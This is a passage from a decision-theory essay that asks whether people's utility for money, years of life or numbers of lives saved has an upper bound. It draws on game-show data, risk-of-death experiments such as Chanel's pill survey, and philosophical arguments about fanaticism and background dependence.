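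The experiment stopped at 6,000 rupees, so it can't establish this ceiling. It also gives us a reason to doubt the calculation. If someone refuses at every amount between 100 and 6,000 rupees, her marginal utility would have to fall by a factor of more than 10^20 over that range. More likely, no concave utility function of the payment describes her choices.

A statistical test also rejected the explanation that she treats x as her starting point and considers only the possible loss of 20 or gain of 30. If she did, she would make the same choice for every x.

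Another experiment in Magdeburg raises a similar problem for the dual theory. People could keep a 10% chance of €40 or swap it for a 20% chance of €10, with the rest of the lottery unchanged. The swap halves the average value of that part of the lottery, but the researchers estimated that 81% of people preferred it in at least seven successive choices. Under the dual theory, this pattern implies absurd caution about large sums.

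### Television game shows

In the Italian show *Affari Tuoi*, each contestant has a closed box containing a prize worth up to €500,000. As she opens other boxes, she learns which prizes are still possible, and the show sometimes offers her money to stop. *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2010) describes a housekeeper who turned down €33,000 when her box contained either €1 or €100,000, and won €1.

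Her choice is one link in a doubling chain. If she maximised expected utility and thought both prizes equally likely, her utility gain from €1 to €100,000 was more than twice her gain from €1 to €33,000. Any upper bound on her utility must be at least as high as her utility at €100,000. An agent with logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, would have made the same choice with more than about €32,000 of other wealth. So would an agent with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, whose utility is bounded above, with more than about €97,000.

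Bombardini and Trebbi found an average coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 1, the value at which constant relative risk aversion changes from unbounded to bounded utility. The coefficients varied widely between contestants, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the formula, taken literally, would give some contestants bounded utility and others unbounded utility. The person who made the offers also knew what was in the contestant's box and tended to offer more when it held a large prize, so contestants could learn something about the odds from an offer.

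Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by using versions of *Deal or No Deal* in which the offers contained no such information. They studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The Dutch version had a top prize of €5 million and an average prize of about €400,000. Dutch contestants accepted offers worth 76% of the average remaining prize, compared with about 91% to 92% in the other two countries, where the prizes were smaller.

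This difference may mean that people become more cautious as the stakes rise, but the countries also differed in wealth, culture and how the shows selected contestants. In classroom versions of the game, the size of the stakes mattered less than what had already happened. Contestants took more risks after eliminating the big prizes, and also after being unusually lucky. If people choose differently between the same sums depending on their earlier luck, no single utility function of money can fit all their choices, so we can't use one to find a ceiling.

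An earlier version of the paper *Deal or No Deal* analysed 53 episodes of the game show from Australia and the Netherlands and estimated an average coefficient of relative risk aversion between roughly 1 and 2, for assumed initial wealth between 0 and 50,000. Coefficients in that range imply bounded utility if they stay constant, but the episodes can't show whether they do for prizes in the billions.

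### The prizes a real test would need

If we assume constant relative risk aversion, we can calculate how large the prizes would have to be. Suppose two agents each have €50,000 and can choose between €1,000 for sure and a small chance of a large prize. One has logarithmic utility. The other has a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1, so her utility is bounded above, and there is a probability at or below which she refuses the gamble however large the prize. To tell the agents apart by this refusal, we need a prize large enough that the logarithmic agent would accept the gamble at that probability.

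| Bounded agent's coefficient | Her probability floor | Prize the logarithmic agent needs at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96% | €87,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.99% | €323,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.20% | €1.1 billion |
| 1.05 | 0.10% | €25 trillion |

A game show could offer the prizes in the first two rows. But if the bounded agent's coefficient is 1.05, the prize has to be about a fortieth of Levy's estimate of the world's total wealth. If we don't assume the coefficient is constant, no prize is large enough for the test, because utility could always level off beyond it.

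Every chance in the table is also below 1 in 32, so people with the threshold Neugebauer proposes would ignore all of these prizes. A doubling chain would let the tester use coin flips instead, but the prizes at the end of the chain would have to be at least as large as those in the table.

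## Evidence from risks of death

A test with money needs enormous prizes partly because the person risks so little to win them. If she risks her life instead, much smaller prizes can reveal a bound on her utility for money.

*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) retells an example that Kenneth Arrow gave in 1966. Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. Continuity implies that they would choose some gamble that yields either five cents or death over a sure two cents. Arrow conceded that this sounds "outrageous at first blush". Like Fishburn's coin flips with a threat of execution, the example is about continuity, not whether utility is bounded.

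In 2004, US regulators valued preventing one death at $5.5 million. Someone who trades money for small risks at that rate would accept a very small risk of death, about one in 180 million, for the extra three cents. Arrow also suggested replacing the cents with a billion dollars, and many people would then find a tiny risk acceptable.

### The pill experiment

In February 1998, Olivier Chanel e-mailed a hypothetical question to the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics, asking whether they would choose and swallow one of a billion identical pills. One pill was lethal and the rest were harmless, and survivors would receive €152,450 tax-free. Of the 64 who answered, 33 refused.

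In January 2009, Chanel put the question again to 57 of the same people and to 63 newer members. This time 77 of the 120 refused, a significantly higher share than before. Among the 57 who answered twice, 12 moved from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had a child between the two surveys. One person who moved to yes pointed out that everyday life involves much bigger risks for smaller rewards.

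The choice was hypothetical, so participants were predicting how they would respond to an offer they did not expect to receive. Chanel and Chichilnisky reply that the participants were colleagues with no reason to lie, and that a review of 74 experiments mostly found no effect of payment on average performance. But Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious when large prizes were real.

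Ignoring small chances doesn't explain the refusals. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold, or the one Neugebauer proposes, to the lethal pill would have taken the money. Most participants also knew what one in a billion means, since 84% had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

### What a refusal implies

Chanel and Chichilnisky divide the payment by the risk and conclude that each person who refused valued their life at more than €152.4 trillion, about seven times the world's gross national product in 1998. This calculation assumes that every euro adds the same utility.

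Without that assumption, let w be a person's present wealth, m the payment and p the risk. If money is no use to her when she is dead, she refuses when

(1 − p) × u(w + m) + p × u(death) ≤ u(w)

which we can rearrange as

u(w + m) − u(death) ≥ (u(w + m) − u(w)) / p

So the difference in utility between living with the money and dying is at least a billion times the utility that the money adds. Expected utility implies only this, not a monetary value for her life.

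If her utility while alive is the logarithm of her wealth plus a constant, and she has €50,000, the payment adds as much utility as €70,000 would at her present marginal utility. Diminishing returns then lower the implied value of her life from €152 trillion to €70 trillion. The published estimates that Chanel and Chichilnisky cite are far lower, from $1.7 million to $7 million. For the implied value to be as low as €7 million, the entire payment would have to add less utility than one extra cent would at her present marginal utility.

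It's more plausible that many of those who refused gave the risk more weight than one in a billion. A person who values every euro equally and her life at €7 million would refuse if she treated the risk as slightly more than 2%, either because she overweighted it or distrusted the pills. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that these people focused on the frightening outcome and disregarded its probability. This explanation fits the 12 people who switched from yes to no better than a change in utility does. For a change in utility to explain the switch, someone who valued her life at €7 million in 1998 would have had to value it more than 20 million times as highly by 2009.

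Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, look for utility functions that would explain why someone whose life is worth between $1.7 million and $7 million would refuse. They treat life as a sum of money l, so a person has l if she refuses the payment r, l + r if she accepts it and survives, and r if she accepts it and dies. The functions −e^(−γx) and −x^(−γ) would both explain the refusal for suitable values of γ, and both are bounded above.

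These fits are not evidence that utility has a ceiling. In the model, a dead person still benefits from the payment, so an agent with l = $7 million would accept certain death for $8 million. The absurd price also remains. With the exponential function and the same l, the agent demands about $300 trillion per life to accept very small risks of death.

The experiment couldn't have revealed an upper bound in any case, because the payment never varied. Three people said the payment was too small, and we don't know what they would have done for ten or a thousand times as much. It couldn't have revealed a lower bound either, because death was the only bad outcome. If someone maximises expected utility and accepted the stated odds, her refusal shows only that the gap between her utility with the payment and any lower bound is at least a billion times the gap between her utility with the payment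 and her present utility.

### Refusing at every probability

According to Blasco and Chichilnisky, some participants would have refused a pill no matter how small the risk of death. That would violate continuity, because an agent who prefers more money and assigns death any finite utility will take a pill if the risk is small enough.

There is little evidence that people would refuse at every probability. The question mentioned only one probability, and neither article reports how many people said they would refuse at any probability. The closest published comment comes from someone with two children who did not want to add any risk, "however tiny it may be". Taken literally, this describes an agent whose infinite or ranked values make it refuse every risk. Another parent's comment was "fully happy and I want nothing more". That person can refuse at every probability without violating continuity,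 because the payment doesn't make their life any better.

Chanel and Chichilnisky also mention utility that is unbounded below as a possible explanation. However, death is a single outcome, so if its utility is finite, an agent will accept some positive risk of it in exchange for a gain, even if there is no limit to how bad other outcomes can be.

Chichilnisky's own solution is to replace continuity with an axiom that requires choices to be sensitive to rare events. Her criterion values a gamble at

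λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term for extreme events)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The second term doesn't shrink as the catastrophe becomes less likely. Blasco and Chichilnisky apply the criterion to the pill with linear utility, a life worth $3 million and a payment of $220,000. If the agent accepts, the first part approaches λ × $3,220,000 as the risk shrinks, while the second stays at (1 − λ) × $220,000. The total approaches λ × $3,000,000 + $220,000. If λ is below about 0.927, this is less than the $3 million she has already, and she refuses at every probability.

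With λ at 0.9, she refuses any risk of death for $300,000 or less, but for any larger payment she accepts a small enough risk. Chichilnisky's criterion therefore implies a minimum payment, below which she refuses even the smallest risk. A ceiling on utility instead implies a maximum risk, above which she refuses any payment. The comments that the payment was too small are consistent with a minimum payment, but also with ordinary expected utility and a very large gap in utility between life and death.

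Since λ can differ from person to person, the criterion fits both those who accepted and those who refused, so the experiment hardly tests it. The criterion also does not handle everyday risks well. Chanel and Chichilnisky explain that with finitely many options, it resembles a mixture of expected utility and attention to the worst outcome. But a person might die today whether or not she takes a pill, so the worst outcome is death in both cases, and only the expected utilities can differ. The criterion explains a refusal only if she thinks life without the pill is free of risk.

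### The highest risk worth taking for any sum

To look for a ceiling, we can keep death as the bad outcome and let the payment grow. What is the highest risk of death that a person would accept for any sum of money? She accepts a risk p for a payment m when

p < (u(w + m) − u(w)) / (u(w + m) − u(death))

As m grows, the right-hand side rises towards

highest acceptable risk = (sup u − u(w)) / (sup u − u(death))

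where sup u now refers to her utility for money while she is alive. If that utility has no ceiling, the limit is 100%, and she accepts any risk short of certain death for a large enough sum. Otherwise the limit is lower.

This is the standard test with death as the baseline, the agent's present life as the sure prize, and life with a fortune as the extreme prize. The highest risk of death she will accept is one minus her probability floor. Aumann's gamble has the same form, but with a risk close to 100%. Here the highest risk she accepts may be 5% or 20%, which is much easier to think about than one in a billion.

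The table shows three agents' answers. Each entry is the yearly spending, for the rest of her life, that would make the agent indifferent. Each agent currently spends $30,000 a year beyond what she needs for bare survival, and x is spending above bare survival in units of $10,000. We set the utility of both death and bare survival at 0.

| Risk of immediate death | 1 − e^(−x) | x/(1 + x) | log(1 + x) |
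|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $32,100 | $31,250 | $30,600 |
| 4% | $45,900 | $35,700 | $32,400 |
| 5% | none | $37,500 | $33,000 |
| 20% | none | $150,000 | $46,600 |
| 50% | none | none | $150,000 |
| 90% | none | none | $10.5 billion |
| Highest acceptable risk | 4.98% | 25% | Any below 100% |

The first agent refuses a 5% risk of death however much money it is offered, while the logarithmic agent accepts it for an extra $3,000 a year. A tester could therefore tell them apart using sums no larger than an ordinary salary.

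Choices about small risks are much less informative. To accept a risk of one in 10,000, the first agent wants about $19 a year and the logarithmic agent about $6. For a risk of one in 1,000, they want about $193 and $56. Each agent's price is almost exactly proportional to the risk, although only the first agent's utility has a ceiling. Most estimates of the value of life come from small risks of this kind, such as those in dangerous jobs.

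### Howard's black pill

The first agent in the table is a simple version of one that Ronald Howard described in a 1980 essay, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagines offering someone x dollars to take a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p, such as $1,000 for a one in 10,000 risk of death. The person uses the payment to buy an annuity, and their utility depends on their remaining years of life and on how much they spend each year beyond what they need to survive.

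Howard's model uses an exponential utility function, which is bounded above, so it has a "maximum acceptable probability of death". *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) describes this as a probability beyond which no amount of money is enough to compensate for the risk. The book also reports how much a medical expert said he would pay to avoid risks of death between one in 1,000 and one in 20. His answers were proportional to the risk to within a factor of two, with a median of $20 million per life. Such answers can't reveal a ceiling, because what he can pay depends on what he owns, so the tester has to ask how much he would accept to take the risk.

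Smith and Keeney (2005), in *Your Money or Your Life*, work out a more detailed case. Jack is a healthy 30-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year and expects to live another 44.15 years. His utility is in units of healthy years, with death at 0. With unlimited money, his expected utility would be 44.15. His limited wealth costs him 1.97 of these units, which leaves 42.18. His highest acceptable risk is therefore

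(44.15 − 42.18) / 44.15 = 1.97 / 44.15 ≈ 4.5%

Jack would refuse a 5% risk of death for all the money in the world. He would take Chanel's pill without hesitation, because a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 42.18 healthy years is an expected loss of about 1.3 seconds of healthy life.

But Jack's ceiling comes from the exponential formula that Smith and Keeney chose to simplify the calculations, just as the ceiling in Holt and Laury's fitted function comes from its formula. The utility of each healthy year can't exceed 1, and it already reaches 0.95 when he spends $40,000. Smith and Keeney offer Jack as an illustration, not as a measurement of anyone's preferences.

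### How strong is a refusal?

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the judge Richard Posner thought people might well demand an infinite sum to face a one-in-two risk of death. If someone refuses a risk p of death no matter how much money she is offered, money can raise her utility by at most p/(1 − p) times the gap in utility between death and her present life. When the risk is one in two, no amount of money could raise her utility by more than that gap.

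Many people would probably say that Posner's claim is true of them. It is not true of the logarithmic agent in the table, who accepts a coin flip for $150,000 a year. But she is indifferent between death and bare survival, which makes her unusually willing to risk death.

Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, objects to models that make the utility of a life depend only on how much a person spends. If utility is proportional to spending and death has utility 0, a coin flip between spending three units and spending one is as good as a coin flip between spending four units and dying. Linnerooth reasonably doubts that the average person would be indifferent between the two.

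If we add 10 to the logarithmic agent's utility whenever she is alive, her utility is still unbounded, but she refuses a coin flip between death and any income below about $3.5 billion a year. If she imagines a few million a year and answers that no sum would be enough, a tester will wrongly conclude that her utility is bounded.

The risk also has to be below 100%. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, points out that no finite sum can compensate a person for certain death, because she couldn't use the money once she was dead. This holds whether or not her utility for money is bounded, and it doesn't mean her life is infinitely valuable. Similarly, Broome argues, if no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, we wouldn't conclude that a dry day has infinite value.

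A steep rise in the price a person demands for accepting a risk of death is not evidence that her utility has a ceiling. *How to value a person’s life* explains that as the risk grows, she becomes less likely to live to spend the compensation, so she demands more of it. Someone who values every dollar equally and her life at $7 million needs 7 × p/(1 − p) million dollars to accept a risk p. That is $7 million for a 50% risk and $693 million for a 99% risk. Her price grows without limit as the risk approaches 100%, but it is finite at every risk below that.

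### Heirs and other prizes

So far the payment has been worthless if the person dies. Jones-Lee (1974), in *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*, developed a model of the money that would compensate people for a change in their risk of death. As Linnerooth describes it, the model has one utility function for wealth if the person lives and another for wealth if she dies and leaves it to her dependants. If we call these L and D, and both are bounded above, the limit becomes

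highest acceptable risk = (sup L − L(w)) / (sup L − sup D)

provided that no bequest is as good for her as her present life.

If Jack valued leaving a vast fortune to his family as much as 20 healthy years of his own, his highest acceptable risk of death would rise from 4.5% to 1.97/24.15, or 8.2%. If he valued it as much as 43 healthy years, he would accept certain death for a large enough payment, since his present life is worth only 42.18 healthy years to him. Someone who would die for a large enough bequest can therefore appear to have unbounded utility when her utility is bounded. A tester can avoid this problem by specifying that the payment lapses if she dies. Howard similarly assumes at first that money left in a person's estate has no value to that person.

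Having children can also make death worse. If Jack's death would leave his children in distress, we might lower its utility from 0 to −20. His highest acceptable risk without a bequest then falls to 1.97/64.15, or 3.1%. Having children can therefore raise or lower the highest acceptable risk, depending on whether the family would receive the money.

The limit also depends on the kind of prize. Suppose a woman refuses a 5% risk of death for any sum of money but would accept a 50% risk to bring back a brother who has died. By the p/(1 − p) rule, unlimited money can add at most one nineteenth of the utility gap between her death and her present life. Having her brother back would add at least the whole gap, which is at least 19 times as much as money could add.

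## Long lives and large populations as prizes

Money makes a poor extreme prize because there is a limit to what it can buy. Philosophers who write about bounded utility mostly use years of happy life or numbers of people instead. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts that a hundredth dollar or apple can be worth less than the first, since dollars and apples are useful only for getting other things. But it argues that one more human life adds the same value however many there already are.

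Many moral theories set no obvious limit on value. On the usual understanding of utilitarianism, helping a million people is a million times as good as helping one to the same extent. Beckstead and Thomas add that giving priority to the badly off, or also caring about equality, doesn't automatically limit value. Even if only the average quality of life matters, there is no obvious limit, because a single blissful life can raise the average as far as we like if it lasts long enough.

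The case against a bound is weaker for the years of one person's life. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the view that the value of extra years is bounded. They doubt this view, but they find a bound on most other goods even less plausible. Clara, whose utility for her own extra years seemed to have a ceiling, might still think that each additional stranger saved from malaria matters as much as the last.

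### Refusing to save vast numbers

In online debates, people sometimes argue that our preferences must resemble a bounded utility function, because hardly anyone will give up something for an extremely small chance of saving lives, however many lives are at stake.

A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* points out that someone could also value saving a billion lives for sure 1,000 times as much as saving a million for sure, but give almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion. A doubling chain with lives saved as the prizes would distinguish this neglect of small probabilities from a ceiling on utility.

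Another comment raises a problem for people who think their utility has a ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough to affect practical decisions, it looks like scope insensitivity, a failure to respond to the size of a number. If it is astronomically high, we can't distinguish it from unbounded utility in practice. The essay's author puts the ceiling very high, somewhat above their hopes for humanity's future.

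### Insensitivity to the number of lives

*Valuing life*, a 2024 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews the experiments on scope insensitivity. In a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people imagined working for an agency that funds medical research and stated how many lives an institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Nearly two thirds of the participants set a higher minimum for the larger population.

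If utility depended only on the number of lives saved, the minimum would be the same in both cases. So no such function, bounded or unbounded, explains these answers, but a function of the number who still die might. Suppose the two medians are one person's answers, and the badness of n deaths is the fourth root of n. Cutting deaths from 15,000 to 6,000 then reduces the badness by about 2.3, and so does cutting them from 290,000 to 190,000. The formula n/(86,400 + n) also fits, with a reduction of 0.083 both times. Badness has no limit under the first formula but can't exceed 1 under the second.

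Both formulas also leave out everyone who dies of anything else. Tens of millions of people die every year, so if participants had been thinking about all deaths, an extra 275,000 people at risk would hardly have changed their answers. They seem to have considered only the people in the question. The study also included a question about aid that would save 4,500 people in refugee camps in Rwanda. Support for the aid fell as the population of the camps rose, although the number of people saved stayed the same.

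Stated valuations can even fall as the numbers rise. In an Israeli study by Kogut and Ritov, people who saw a picture of eight children who needed $300,000 for cancer treatment donated much less than people who saw only one of those children, who needed the same amount. Slovic and colleagues found that compassion can begin to decline with as few as two people.

A ceiling on utility can't explain a fall, because an agent with bounded utility still prefers saving eight children to saving one. Each participant saw only one version, so none of them said that one child mattered more than eight. Slovic thinks people were reacting with their feelings, which respond to numbers roughly as the eye responds to light. We notice a faint light in a dark room but not in a bright one. Feelings may well level off, but Slovic sharply separates how people value lives from how they ought to. When he first saw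 the flattening curve that prospect theory uses for gains, he told Amos Tversky that it was terrible and asked whether we want to behave that way.

If someone's valuations flatten as the numbers grow, we can test whether this is a settled preference by showing her both numbers together and letting her revise her answers. We should also measure the prizes against each other instead of against money. A donor might give $50 whether her donation helps one child or eight simply because she can spare $50. A preference for saving 1,000 children for sure over a coin flip between saving a larger number and saving none, however large that number is, would be much better evidence of a ceiling on her utility.

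### Varying only the background

If an agent's utility is a bounded function of all the good in the world, then how close her utility is to its upper bound depends on how much good exists elsewhere or existed long ago, even though she can't affect it.

For example, suppose her utility equals the number of happy lives that ever exist, in billions, up to a maximum of 200. She can create 1 billion happy lives for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 50 billion. If the world will contain 100 billion happy lives besides any she creates, the sure option adds 1 to her expected utility and the gamble adds 5, so she gambles. If it will contain 195 billion, the sure option still adds 1, but the gamble adds only 0.5, because creating 50 billion lives would now raise her utility by only 5. She therefore refuses the same gamble.

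Not every utility ceiling has this effect. The table gives the probability floors for three bounded agents when the sure prize is 1 billion extra lives.

| Background lives (billions) | x, capped at 200 | x/(1 + x) | 1 − 2^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98% | 50% |
| 195 | 20% | 0.51% | 50% |

The second agent becomes more willing to take long shots as the background grows, because the sure prize covers a smaller part of the remaining distance to her ceiling. The third agent's choices don't change, because a background of b billion lives multiplies all her utility differences by the same factor, 2^(−b). Her utility function is an exception to background dependence, which Wilkinson treats as a general feature of concave and bounded utility functions.

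A tester can therefore keep the offer fixed and vary only the background. If the agent's answers change, her utility isn't proportional to the number of lives, but it could still be unbounded. An agent with utility log(1 + x) refuses the 10% chance of 50 billion lives when there are no background lives and accepts it when there are 100 billion.

We learn more if her answers never change with the background. The only increasing utility functions of the total that make every choice independent of a known background are straight lines and exponential curves. If she also refuses even one gamble that would create more lives on average than the sure option, her utility function must be an exponential curve that levels off towards a ceiling. As with Rabin's theorem, we have to assume that the pattern holds at every level, since we can ask about only a few.

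### The Egyptology objection

Wilkinson uses background dependence to argue against bounded views, as do Beckstead and Thomas. It seems absurd that we should have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with lives in another galaxy. Suppose n happy lives will exist there with probability p, whatever we do. We can create a far larger number of lives here if those lives exist, or we can create only n lives in a different event whose probability is a trillion times smaller than p. The first option offers many more lives with a much higher probability. But an agent with utility x/(1 + x), where x is now the number of lives, prefers the second if n is at least a trillion. If the distant lives exist, her utility is already so close to its upper bound that no number of extra lives can add more than a trillionth to it, whereas creating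 n lives in a world that would otherwise have none adds almost a full unit.

Uncertainty about the background population also causes trouble. We can illustrate an argument from *Tiny probabilities of great value* with small numbers. A donor can create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet has a 10% chance of having no happy lives and a 9% chance of having each number from 1 to 10. Suppose her gamble succeeds exactly when the planet has no happy lives. The total numbers of happy lives in the universe are then as follows.

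| Total happy lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she takes the sure life | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| If she gambles | 9% | 9% | 10% |

Gambling only moves a 1% chance from one life to 11, so anyone who prefers more lives to fewer should gamble. Without the planet, an agent with utility x/(1 + x) would take the sure life, so her choice has to depend on lives she can't affect.

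But the agent with logarithmic utility does so too, and she would also take the sure life if there were no planet. The objection counts against any utility function that makes an agent cautious about numbers of lives, whether or not the function is bounded. Wilkinson acknowledges in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the version with an independent background leads to almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. Someone who finds the objection decisive should also accept the 10% chance of 11 lives in an otherwise empty universe.

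Wilkinson's second objection concerns the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Suppose an agent would prefer a safe option to a risky one whatever she discovered about the valley. With the right kind of uncertainty about its history, the risky option can still give her a better chance of reaching any given total, so she should choose it until she has done the research, even though she knows in advance that the research would change her mind.

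An agent who maximises expected utility can't be in this position if her utility is bounded above and below. Her expected utility under uncertainty is an average over the possible histories, so if the safe option were better for every history, it would be better on average. She avoids the inconsistency, but only because her choice depends on what the history was, so she still faces the Egyptology objection.

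Unbounded views still have some background dependence. Suppose we can choose between two St. Petersburg tickets that pay in happy lives, one valid if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. The tickets are equally good. Now suppose that someone in ancient Egypt held a heads ticket that depended on the same coin and the same later tosses. If we also choose heads, there is a one-half chance of no lives in total, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on. Tails is now better, because choosing it replaces the one-half chance of no lives with a one-half chance of 2 and leaves the other probabilities the same.

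Wilkinson credits this problem to Jeffrey Russell and responds by requiring us to ignore the background only when it is probabilistically independent of our options. This restriction seems reasonable, since most of what happened in Egypt has nothing to do with the outcome of our choices. But it means that nobody with transitive preferences who prefers better chances of more lives can ignore the background in every case.

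### Other costs of timidity

Timid agents also have to refuse some trades in which the possible loss is very small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. We can change the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise save nobody. An agent who gets close enough to the upper bound of her utility will refuse one of these changes, because a 0.1% chance of losing one life matters more to her than a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many.

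A ceiling can also make an agent prefer a tiny chance of a small benefit to a near-certain larger one. In another of their examples, the citizens of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived equally well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose the total good is a million units if there was no conspiracy and 9 units if there was, and the chance of a conspiracy is one in 10,000. With utility x/(1 + x), adding 1 unit if there was no conspiracy raises expected utility by about 10^-12. Adding a thousandth of a unit only if there was a conspiracy raises it by about 10^-9. The bounded agent prefers the second option because it raises expected utility about a thousand times as much, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

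Wilkinson also argues that a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when we multiply all their values by the same number. An agent with utility x/(1 + x) fails this test. She prefers a 60% chance of 0.03 units to a sure 0.01, but when both prizes are multiplied by 100, she prefers a sure 1 to a 60% chance of 3. An agent who passes the test but still refuses to be a fanatic must accept that there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a minute prize at the higher one. Agents with a probability threshold behave this way.

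These examples make bounded utility less attractive as a moral theory. They are weaker evidence about anyone's actual preferences, because people can have preferences they would be embarrassed to defend.

### Counting only one's own difference

One reply to the Egyptology objection is that an agent's bounded utility need not cover the whole world. She might care about how many lives she herself saves, with each life adding less utility than the last. What happened in Egypt would then be irrelevant, because she didn't cause it.

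Beckstead and Thomas point to objections that Greaves and colleagues raised against this approach in 2022. One difficulty appears when many people follow it. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can save one life for sure or take an independent 1% chance of saving 1,000. If each donor's utility is x/(1 + x), where x is the number of lives she saves, they all choose the sure option and together save 1,000 lives. If they all gambled, they would save 10,000 on average, with a 99.996% chance of saving at least 1,000. A donor who cares about the people and not just her own record has a reason to gamble. Wilkinson makes a similar point about why long shots seem more reasonable in morality than in a single person's life.

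The reply is more convincing when the prize is the agent's own life. Someone choosing between 10 more years and a chance of 50 has no reason to care how long the pharaohs lived. Her own past may still matter if her utility depends on the total length of her life. In that case, if she lost her memory, she might need to find out her age before deciding. Beckstead and Thomas think dependence on unaffected goods can seem strange even when those goods are nearby. But it doesn't seem absurd for a 90-year-old to weigh further years differently from a 20-year-old.

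A tester therefore has to establish what the agent's utility depends on. If varying the number of distant lives makes no difference, the tester should vary the number of lives the agent has already saved, or the years she has already lived.

### First answers and considered answers

Wilkinson thinks our first reactions to tiny probabilities deserve little weight. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Participants in a third study wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Few people would defend these judgments after thinking them through.

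This is a good reason to distrust a quick refusal of a one-in-a-million chance, but a much weaker reason to distrust a refusal in a doubling chain, where every gamble is a coin flip. Refusals in the chain are instead open to doubt because nobody can easily picture 10^10 lives, let alone 10^80. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions may be unreliable both for this reason and because we can't help suspecting a trick.

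Which answers should count depends on why we want to know. A charity that wants to predict donations needs people's first answers, even if they are confused. If we want to know what a person values, it makes sense to show her the consequences of her answers and let her change them, as Savage expected people to do with their choices in Allais's problem. A donor who gave more to help one child than to help eight would probably correct herself at once.

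She may find a refusal of long shots harder to revise. Wilkinson's first argument for fanaticism assumes that we shouldn't be timid, but he admits that someone might reasonably find timidity easier to accept than fanaticism. She may conclude from the other arguments that every life counts equally, and then from the proofs about infinite lotteries that her utility must have a ceiling, so her considered answer could depend on which she heard last.

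We can reduce this problem by presenting both sets of arguments, varying their order from person to person, and asking again some weeks later. Surveys about enormous benefits could do the same, and should also offer lives on both sides of each choice and include coin flips as well as tiny chances. If someone still says she would never stake 10 billion lives on a coin flip for any larger number, that is better evidence of a ceiling than any first reaction to Pascal's mugging.
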